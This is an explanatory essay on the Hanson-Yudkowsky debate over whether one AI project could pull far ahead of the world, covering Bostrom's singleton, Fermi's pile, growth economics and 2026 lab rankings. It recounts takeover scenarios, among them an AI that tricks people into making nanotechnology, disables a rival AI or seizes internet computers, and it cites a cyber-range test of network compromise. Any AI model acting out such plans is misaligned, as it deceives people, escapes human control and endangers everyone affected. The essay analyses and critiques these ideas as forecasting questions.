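The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had raised the question of supplies in his comment on Vinge's essay. He thought any group that went through a singularity would still need necessities and protection, and that physical power would still depend on dealing with everybody else. Vinge replied that such beings would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure. Neither said how soon, although the timing largely determines whether the rest of the world would have any chance to bargain.

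### Singletons and arms races

Bostrom calls a world with one winner a "singleton". On 8 September 1998, he defined it for the Extropians list as a power with no external competition, so that only physical nature and its own standards limit its behavior. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form in the not-too-distant future. A singleton need not be peaceful inside, since it could choose to contain a "tooth-and-claw ecology".

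Bostrom was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton that November. He explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and that the idea had more to do with global efficiency. He contrasted this with a model of Hanson's in which rival colonists waste the resources of space by racing to claim them, which a singleton could prevent. The hypothesis did not specify what goal a singleton would pursue.

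The published version, in Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), is broader still. It describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone has reason to follow and enforce.

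A singleton could therefore form without a local explosion, for example if countries created one by treaty over a century. A local explosion is a faster route, because an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use that lead to stop others from catching up. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. His main evidence was the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations. That trend supports the slow political route, but it is not evidence that one laboratory could get ahead of the rest of the world. It is also uneven, since the number of independent countries has risen greatly since 1945.

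Bostrom saw large advantages in a good singleton, such as an end to arms races, but also danger in a bad one. When a state fails today, its people may emigrate, and more successful neighbors may overtake it or serve as a model for reform. Nothing outside a singleton could correct it, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever, so the goals of a local winner would matter a great deal. Hanson had been uneasy about such schemes for years. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* describes a 1994 exchange with Drexler in which Hanson doubted that the transition to nanotechnology would be as sudden as Drexler feared. He also feared trying to solve politics "by creating nano-robots to rule us all".

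The race to build superintelligence first might be worse than its outcome. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined two countries with military programs to create superintelligence, each convinced that whoever succeeded first would win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take very big risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". The danger comes from the countries' belief that the first to succeed wins everything, even if that belief is wrong. A small gap between them wouldn't help, because a close rival is the reason to hurry.

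### Dreams of autarky

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that futurists expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. He noted that most intelligent, well-informed people did not share the Extropians' expectation of enormous change, and that each side could accuse the other of bias. People who expected such change should therefore look hard for their own biases, and he thought the expectation of autarky was one.

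To explain this, Hanson pointed out that a cell makes most of what it needs, a body needs little more than food, water, air and some warmth, and until a few centuries ago most people lived in small, self-sufficient tribes. The worldwide division of labor is very recent. It has made people rich, but human minds evolved without it, and Hanson suspected that futurists unconsciously picture a self-sufficient tribe when they imagine the future. He saw the same picture in hopes for early space colonies, private law, nanotechnology, human-like AI and a "local singularity", his term for a local explosion.

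In discussing nanotechnology, he put manufacturing at about 15% of GDP and physical capital for manufacturing at about 5%. Control over atoms would directly make only that 5% cheap, and in an economy that doubles every fifteen years, saving 5% is worth about one year of growth. Making nearly everything cheap would also require automating the whole process inside one device, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors, which would take AI far more advanced than any in existence. This is a good objection to nanotechnology as a route to sudden change, but it has less force against Yudkowsky, who expected the AI to come first and do the automating.

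Hanson wrote that every local singularity scenario depends on two assumptions. The first is that progress in some technology depends only on advances that a small group can keep making at will. The second is that this technology alone is enough to take over the world. He wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology. Chip design, for example, kept getting harder, and the industry continued to make progress because a richer world could spend more on it. Among regions isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

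A bias can explain why people believe something without showing that the belief is false. Hanson granted that self-sufficient systems are physically possible, but he doubted that people would choose to build them, because small isolated groups were becoming more capable but remained far behind small connected groups, which were also improving.

One of Hanson's forecasts has held up poorly. In the first version of the essay, which he posted to the list on 9 September 1999, he suggested that software might be much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human. But AI companies built single models with very broad knowledge, which could hold a human-like conversation well before they outdid experts at mathematics or programming. Hanson was more accurate about dependence on suppliers. The companies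 that train these models rely on chips, memory and equipment from many countries, and shortages have already raised their costs.

Hanson had made this argument before. In 1996 Dan Clemmensen told the list that nanotechnology would make almost anything cheaper to produce locally than to transport, so anyone who wished could leave the global economy. Hanson answered that efficient production was only part of what drives an economy, because firms also have to invent products, market them and retool for new ones.

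David Blenkinsop, another list member, compared a local singularity to a military coup. Hanson replied that people have feared coups since ancient times and watch for them, whereas a sudden technical advance might give power to a group that few people were watching or could stop. But he found this possibility hard to take seriously, and he agreed with Blenkinsop that technology advances by trial and error, too haltingly to allow an easy takeover.

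On 17 September 1999, Yudkowsky conceded, despite his plan for the basement, that a sudden takeover would probably require at least a small country or a major corporation, and more likely a large country. He wrote that a small laboratory could manage it only if AI had already reached "semiautomated design" when nanotechnology arrived. He still thought that even crude nanotechnology could be used to conquer most countries if it could get past the security around weapons of mass destruction and set off small explosions in exactly the right places. Hanson replied that this vastly underestimated the problem that defeats Pinky and the Brain, cartoon mice who try and fail to take over the world in every episode.

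Max More argued that even a superintelligence would need money and people's help, which supports Hanson. He expected it to speed up other businesses slightly as it joined the world economy. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from combining people with machines more closely, and could then spread quickly. But he expected physical change to take time unless mature nanotechnology and robotics appeared before the superintelligence did. On the pace of physical change, he and Yudkowsky differed mainly about what an AI could build for itself, and how soon.

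Hanson's argument applies less easily to invention than to production. In July 2000, Chris Hibbert told him that people also depend on one another for discoveries, and that the essay should have made more of this. Hanson replied that the case for this was "reasonably strong" but weaker than the case about production. One reason may be that ideas are much easier to import than goods, since a secretive laboratory can read everyone else's papers without publishing its own.

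### When technology spreads faster than a leader pulls away

Anders Sandberg had examined this imbalance in his 1998 comment on Vinge. If having one advanced technology helps a group get the next one, small differences between groups grow exponentially. Trade, publication and imitation counteract this growth. He argued that the outcome depends on which process is faster.

Suppose a leader is 10% ahead, and each year its advantages widen the lead by half before copying removes a fixed share of the widened lead. If copying removes one third, the lead stays at 10%. If it removes 40%, the lead shrinks by a tenth each year, to about 3.5% after a decade. If it removes 20%, the lead grows by a fifth each year, to about 62% after a decade.

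Sandberg's example of fast copying was the mobile phone. In the 1980s Swedes called it "yuppie-nalle", the yuppie's teddy bear, because hardly anyone but the rich had one. By 1998 a sizable part of the population had one. He cited a graph suggesting that new technologies were spreading faster and faster, but warned that this speed matters only relative to how fast newer ones appear. Trade also gives a leader a reason to share knowledge, since better-informed partners make better customers, but the most advanced groups may trade their knowledge mostly with one another.

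Sandberg thought a small group would have trouble staying ahead in everything because it would lack the specialists. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely would be somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size. Machines that can do skilled work weaken this argument, because a project with one very capable program could run thousands of copies, each working on a different specialty.

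He also listed what it would take for a technology to give its first owner power over everyone else. There would have to be no way to counter it, whether with another technology or with simple measures such as hiding or infiltration. The owner would need a large enough lead to block all competing work, the ability to detect that work, and the willingness to use the technology despite the risk of desperate, irrational counterattacks. Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions, because the United States could not prevent other countries from developing them. Sandberg expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to have similar trouble, because many prototypes and competing groups would come first. The nuclear example may understate what a superintelligence could do, since a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, might be able to find hidden laboratories and design better versions of itself.

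Copying can also fail when the knowledge is public. Damien Sullivan pointed out on the list that poorer countries often could not make Western products even when people there understood how to, because production also relied on general literacy, dependable contracts and trust.

### What six months is worth

A lead in time means very different things at different speeds. Take two developers on the same exponential curve, with the follower six months behind. The follower is now where the leader was six months ago, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

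2^(lead time/doubling time).

| Doubling time | Doublings in six months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1/30 | 1.02 |
| 2 years | 1/4 | 1.19 |
| 1 year | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 |
| 2 weeks | 13 | about 8,200 |

A developer with a fixed lead in time stays ahead by the same factor when the growth rate is steady, and that factor increases only while growth is speeding up. On the hyperbola Y = 100/(100 − t), a developer six months ahead leads by 1% in year 50 and by a factor of 2 in year 99. The leader's Y reaches infinity half a year before the follower's.

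Even a leader with 64 times the capacity of each follower could have less capacity than all the followers combined. If a thousand followers were all six months behind, together they would have about 16 times the leader's capacity. Whether that would help them depends on how well their separate capacities combine. Yudkowsky's remark that one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees is a reason to think they might combine badly.

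Copying shortens the lead. If followers can reproduce everything the leader does within a week, the leader is only about 17% ahead even with a doubling time of one month. But a follower who needs six months to copy something stays close in an economy that doubles every 15 years and falls far behind in one that doubles every month. Hanson's combination of fast and widespread growth therefore requires technology to spread within weeks. Software can spread that fast if the owner sells it or somebody steals it, but factories and skilled organizations have always taken much longer.

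Trade gives the follower some of the leader's income without changing the leader's technical lead. Suppose the leader produces 64 units and the follower 1, and the leader spends 5% of its output on land and energy that the follower was not using. The follower's income rises by 3.2 units to 4.2, while the leader keeps 60.8, so the gap in income falls from 64-fold to about 14-fold. This works only if the leader needs the land and energy and is not strong enough to take them.

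### The gaps in late 2026

By public measures, the leading AI developers are close together. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, ranks OpenAI's model second, behind Anthropic's. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind, but they are spreading. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a congressional report that found American companies adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize.

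OpenAI's estimates give a rough idea of how much such a delay matters. Its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, so a rival on the same path seven months behind would have agents that succeed half as often. That is a serious handicap, but because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, it can't show how far ahead a leader might eventually get.

On other tasks, one generation of models can differ greatly from the next. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reports that both models compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access, so it doesn't show that they could defeat a well-defended rival. But a leader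 could break into networks to hold others back, and a follower could do so to steal the leader's work. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the public rankings may understate or overstate the real gaps.

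## Restatements from 2006 to 2008

Before their main debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson each restated their case for readers outside the Extropian circle, Yudkowsky in a chapter for a book on global catastrophes and Hanson in an article for an engineering magazine. In June 2008 they had a first exchange on Overcoming Bias, the blog where both were posting.

### Fermi's pile

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) kept his earlier account of self-improvement almost unchanged, but added an answer to readers who doubted a sudden jump because AI research had always been slow.

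He told the story of the first nuclear reactor. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", at a time when splitting a handful of nuclei took hours or weeks. Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago piled up layers of uranium and graphite. A uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, and these can split other nuclei. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1.

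The team added layers steadily, and Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 at about the 57th. On 2 December 1942 he had the last control rod pulled out in stages. The radiation rose and leveled off after each pull until the final one, when *k* was 1.0006 and the radiation kept climbing. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a later retelling, reports that the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, by which time it had increased 16,000-fold.

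Yudkowsky drew two lessons from the pile. The first was that slow AI research doesn't imply a slow AI, since physicists took years to build the pile but the reaction ran at the speed of neutrons. The second was that a smooth increase in *k* can have an abrupt effect, because an improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements is very different from one that leads to 1.0006. His 1998 model of a seed AI had the same threshold.

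But a process that crosses the threshold can still be slow. With a *k* of 1.0006, a reaction needs about 1,155 rounds to double (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.0006). A round in Fermi's pile took about a tenth of a second on average, which gives the two minutes. If each round of an AI's self-improvement took a week, its pace would take 22 years to double, and in that time it would make only twice as many improvements as an AI with a *k* of 0.9994. With one-hour rounds, doubling would take 48 days. The length of a round matters as much as *k*, and rounds are long for an AI that has to design and carry out a new training run for each improvement.

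Yudkowsky also explained in the chapter why the pile was slow. About 0.65% of the neutrons come out seconds late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If it had reached the same *k* on the prompt neutrons alone, it would have doubled roughly every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this and stopped well short of that point. Nobody has a theory that would let an AI developer do the same. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a product of about 0.6 for AI research in 2026, which is an attempt to measure something like *k*, but with far larger errors.

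Turchin, in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, objects that self-improvement is a different kind of process from a chain reaction. One difference is that improvements, unlike fissions, may get harder as the easy ones run out, so AI's *k* could fall below 1 again. Yudkowsky himself called the analogy loose. The analogy is a good answer to people who think slow research rules out a sudden jump, but it gives no reason to expect *k* to exceed 1.

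He gave human evolution as a second example. Natural selection acted on our ancestors at a fairly steady rate and left people with brains only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet people build skyscrapers. This suggests that small changes in a brain can have very large effects. The example is weaker evidence that these effects come quickly, since people with modern brains spent tens of thousands of years accumulating knowledge before they built skyscrapers.

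### Three ways to finish first

The chapter also changed the plan for how an AI would begin to act in the physical world. In 2000 Yudkowsky had wanted a nanotechnology laboratory in his institute's basement. In 2006 he imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and pays or tricks somebody into mixing the proteins that arrive by post. The AI would rely on these suppliers instead of its own laboratory, at least until the proteins worked. Yudkowsky thought building the first crude nanotechnology this way might take about a week.

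He then defined a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome for life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to pass some key threshold. He gave three examples:

- One AI's self-improvement becomes self-sustaining, and it reaches superintelligence within weeks, before any other project gets that far.
- Two AIs are almost level, but one solves protein folding three days before the other and gets nanotechnology six hours before it. It uses the six hours to disable its rival.
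- The first AI to take over the computers on the internet keeps them from all the others.

The second and third examples broaden the case for a single winner because neither requires one project to be far ahead in intelligence, only to be the first to gain an advantage that lets it shut out everyone else. Solving protein folding has turned out not to give that advantage. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most natural proteins by the early 2020s, but nanotechnology did not follow within days. Designing molecular machines is harder than predicting the shapes of existing proteins, so this is stronger evidence against the timetable than against the general idea.

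### Three schools of singularity

In September 2007, Yudkowsky (2007) complained on his institute's blog that people were mashing three schools of thought into "Singularity paste". He identified a core claim and a strong claim for each school.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
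| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be weirder than most science fiction | Only a mind as smart as a superhuman one could predict it, so the future after that is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which creates positive feedback | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows rapidly | Good, Yudkowsky |

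Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law to 2099, well past the arrival of AI smarter than people. The strong event horizon claim rules out any such prediction, and the strong intelligence explosion claim implies that it is wrong, because progress would speed up once the researchers thought at the speed of transistors.

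The other two strong claims also conflict. If the future is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict that intelligence will surge until it reaches physical limits. The conflict disappears if only the machines' actions are unpredictable and not their capabilities, but that is a weaker claim. Vinge had already dropped the strong version in 1998.

Yudkowsky wanted each school to have premises and a conclusion. He criticized the Extropians' old definition of the singularity as the moment when progress is fastest, because nothing followed from it. He also described a fourth meaning, "apocalyptism", which he attributed to people who had heard about the singularity third-hand and dismissed it as a religion for geeks. He was less careful about the history, crediting Vinge with coining the word although Ulam had used it in print in 1958.

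Hanson doesn't fit any of the schools. He expected long periods of steady growth with rare jumps between them, and thought economists could say a good deal about life after the next jump. His argument also did not depend on machines designing better machines.

### Hanson's article for engineers

Hanson's *Economics of the Singularity* appeared in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. He defined a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by very fast and uneven change. By this definition, the farming and industrial revolutions were both singularities.

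Hanson kept the growth modes of his earlier paper and rounded the numbers. By the rounded figures, the farming economy grew about 250 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy, which doubled every 15 years, grew 60 times faster than the farming economy. He predicted that a similar jump would make the economy double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

Those numbers are inconsistent. Dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing by 60 gives three months. A range of a week to a month requires starting from the 6.3-year doubling time in Hanson's three-mode formula, which gives 9 to 38 days. He seems to have combined the current growth rate from one of his old fits with the forecast from the other.

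The date has a similar problem. The economy had already doubled ten times under industry, compared with nine times under hunting and seven under farming, so by that standard the next mode was overdue. Animal brains had doubled in size 16 times, which Hanson took to imply a transition by about 2075. The six more doublings needed to reach 16 would take until 2098 at 15 years each, so the 2075 date also assumes that industrial growth will speed up. Yet Hanson reported in the same article that growth had been fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, with little sign of recent acceleration.

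His argument about the cause does not depend on these figures. As in his earlier work, he reasoned that an innovation in one small sector cannot speed up the economy much. Farming, mining, energy, construction and transport were each a few percent of a rich economy. But about two thirds of income went directly to wages, and much of the rest paid for labor indirectly. The shortage of human time and attention was the only one that affected the whole economy, so he looked for something that could replace them.

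Hanson still thought emulations were the best chance of this within a century. The first might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. He also pictured the ranking of jobs in his 1998 model as a landscape, with the jobs people do best on high ground and machines as a rising sea. So far, machines had taken over few jobs at a time and raised the value of those that remained. Emulations would be about as good as people at most jobs, making the landscape nearly flat, so a small fall in their price would let them take over a vast number of jobs at once.

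Growth would then speed up, partly because, as in his earlier work, factories can turn out workers quickly and computers keep getting cheaper. He now thought the quick supply of workers could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. He also took into account that a faster economy uses more computers and spends more on improving them, so they get better faster. His main 1998 model leaves out this effect.

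None of these effects requires machines to become more intelligent than people. Hanson wrote that human-level machines would be enough, regardless of how fast they improved afterwards. But he did not calculate the combined size of the three effects, and his main 1998 model gives only a tenfold speed-up. The 60-fold to 250-fold range is based only on history.

The AI systems of 2026 are also less evenly capable than Hanson expected emulations to be. They are far better at some tasks than others, even within AI research, which makes a sudden jump in growth less likely than his model suggests.

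Hanson did expect concentration among workers. Investors would copy the few most productive minds, so trillions of workers might be copies of a handful of docile people. Many owners and firms would still compete, unlike in Yudkowsky's outcome. Hanson mentioned that outcome too, and said "a few" people had the idea that one machine might go through a series of innovations unnoticed within a week and take over the world.

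### The exchange of June 2008

On 20 June, Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* applied a distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case at hand, while an outside view is based on statistics from similar cases. A team writing a textbook, for instance, will usually predict its finishing date better from how long other textbooks took than from its own plans. Hanson had told the Extropians' list in 2005, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement".

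He cited the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry as similar cases. He argued that early adopters had gained an advantage in each transition, but a smaller one each time. He therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He suggested three causes for the trend.

One was that each doubling time contained fewer generations. If a generation lasts 25 years, the economy doubled once every 10,000 generations among hunters, once every 36 among farmers and in less than one among industrial workers. If a head start lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time, the people who have it have had fewer and fewer generations to outbreed everyone else. Hanson acknowledged that this depends on the length of a generation. Machines could reverse the trend, because if copying a mind takes an hour and the economy doubles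 every two weeks, each doubling contains 336 generations.

He had more confidence in the other two causes. People had become better at sharing information, so a new idea could spread without its inventors displacing others. They had also come to depend on one another over larger areas. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders. A reader objected that farming and industrial methods are hard to hide, whereas the owner of an AI can keep its code on a server. The objection is fair because past sharing is a poor guide to a project that can keep its methods secret.

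Yudkowsky answered the next day with an imaginary dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. In it, Plato argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must likewise come from death, and souls must survive in Hades. His opponent asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns out and stays out. Plato accuses him of making excuses to avoid the outside view.

Yudkowsky argued that outside views work when the same kind of process happens repeatedly, as with Christmas shopping. When the internal causes differ, the result depends on which comparison one picks, and people who pick different ones have no way to settle their disagreement. Engineers achieved the first Moon landing by calculating how the spacecraft's parts would behave, but Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understood AI nearly that well. He thought an inside view of something so poorly understood could support even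 a tentative conclusion only if the arguments were extremely lopsided.

In *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson replied that he had never said outside views always win, only that both inside and outside views are useful. He argued that uncertainty weakens inside views too, because forecasters have more possible values to choose from and more room to disagree about which factors matter. On inequality, the only argument he had seen so far was that nobody knew enough to rule out a huge amount of it, which he called "a pretty weak argument".

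Yudkowsky then listed four differences, and he thought any one of them would make it impossible to predict the next doubling time from past ones: an AI that can improve every part of itself, thought at the speed of transistors, molecular manufacturing, and minds that design other minds with chosen motives. Hanson answered that people had always been improving their methods of improvement, along with everything else. The four differences are good reasons to distrust a forecast that the next doubling time will be a week to a month, but they don't show that one project would keep the gains, which was Hanson's question.

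One blogger had classed the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by his count had never come true, while Hanson had classed it with growth transitions and found the next one overdue. Yudkowsky later called such disputes "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Hanson objected in a comment on the post that his case had always included much more than that one growth projection.

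### Older texts in the main debate

When the debate resumed in November, both men went back to these texts and to older ones. The posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book include these cases:

| Older text or idea | Post in 2008 | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas Engelbart, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) | *Engelbart as UberTool?* (Hanson, 13 November) | A real test of whether a team that improves its own tools can pull far ahead |
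| *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008) | *Friendly Teams* (Hanson, 15 November) | Explaining why some transitions favor the first mover more than others |
| *The Outside View's Domain* (June 2008) | *The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 18 November) | Defending cautious forecasts from internal causes |
| Hanson's upload scenario (1994) | *Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson, November) | Describing a fast transition with many competitors |
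| The story of Fermi's pile (2006) | *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, November) | Showing how a cycle can begin to sustain itself |
| *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) | Same title (Hanson, November) | Arguing that people overestimate self-sufficiency |
| Bostrom's singleton | *Singletons Rule OK* (Yudkowsky, November) | Answering Hanson's worry that talk of a single winner invites conflict |
| Lenat's EURISKO | *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, December) | An example of a program that changed its own rules and still ran out of improvements |

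Engelbart's project was the only new evidence. On 12 November Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves its tools, uses them to make better ones, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He thought Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had come closest to trying this. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the team failed because its output did too little to improve the team itself. Engelbart had never expected to take over the world, and one failed project isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

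Hanson also returned to the question of what counts as a fair comparison. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he argued that similarity depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a hammer and a mask have the same color and texture, that similarity matters to someone choosing wall art but doesn't help estimate the cost of carrying them. He thought growth economics supplied the right features for comparing AI with farming and industry.

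In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky accepted that farming was a watershed, but for a different reason. He doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought. He thought farming mattered because settled life led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. But neighboring peoples copied writing too, so on his account farming is no better a precedent for a local explosion. The human brain is a better precedent for his view because it did leave every other species behind, though other species had no way to copy it.
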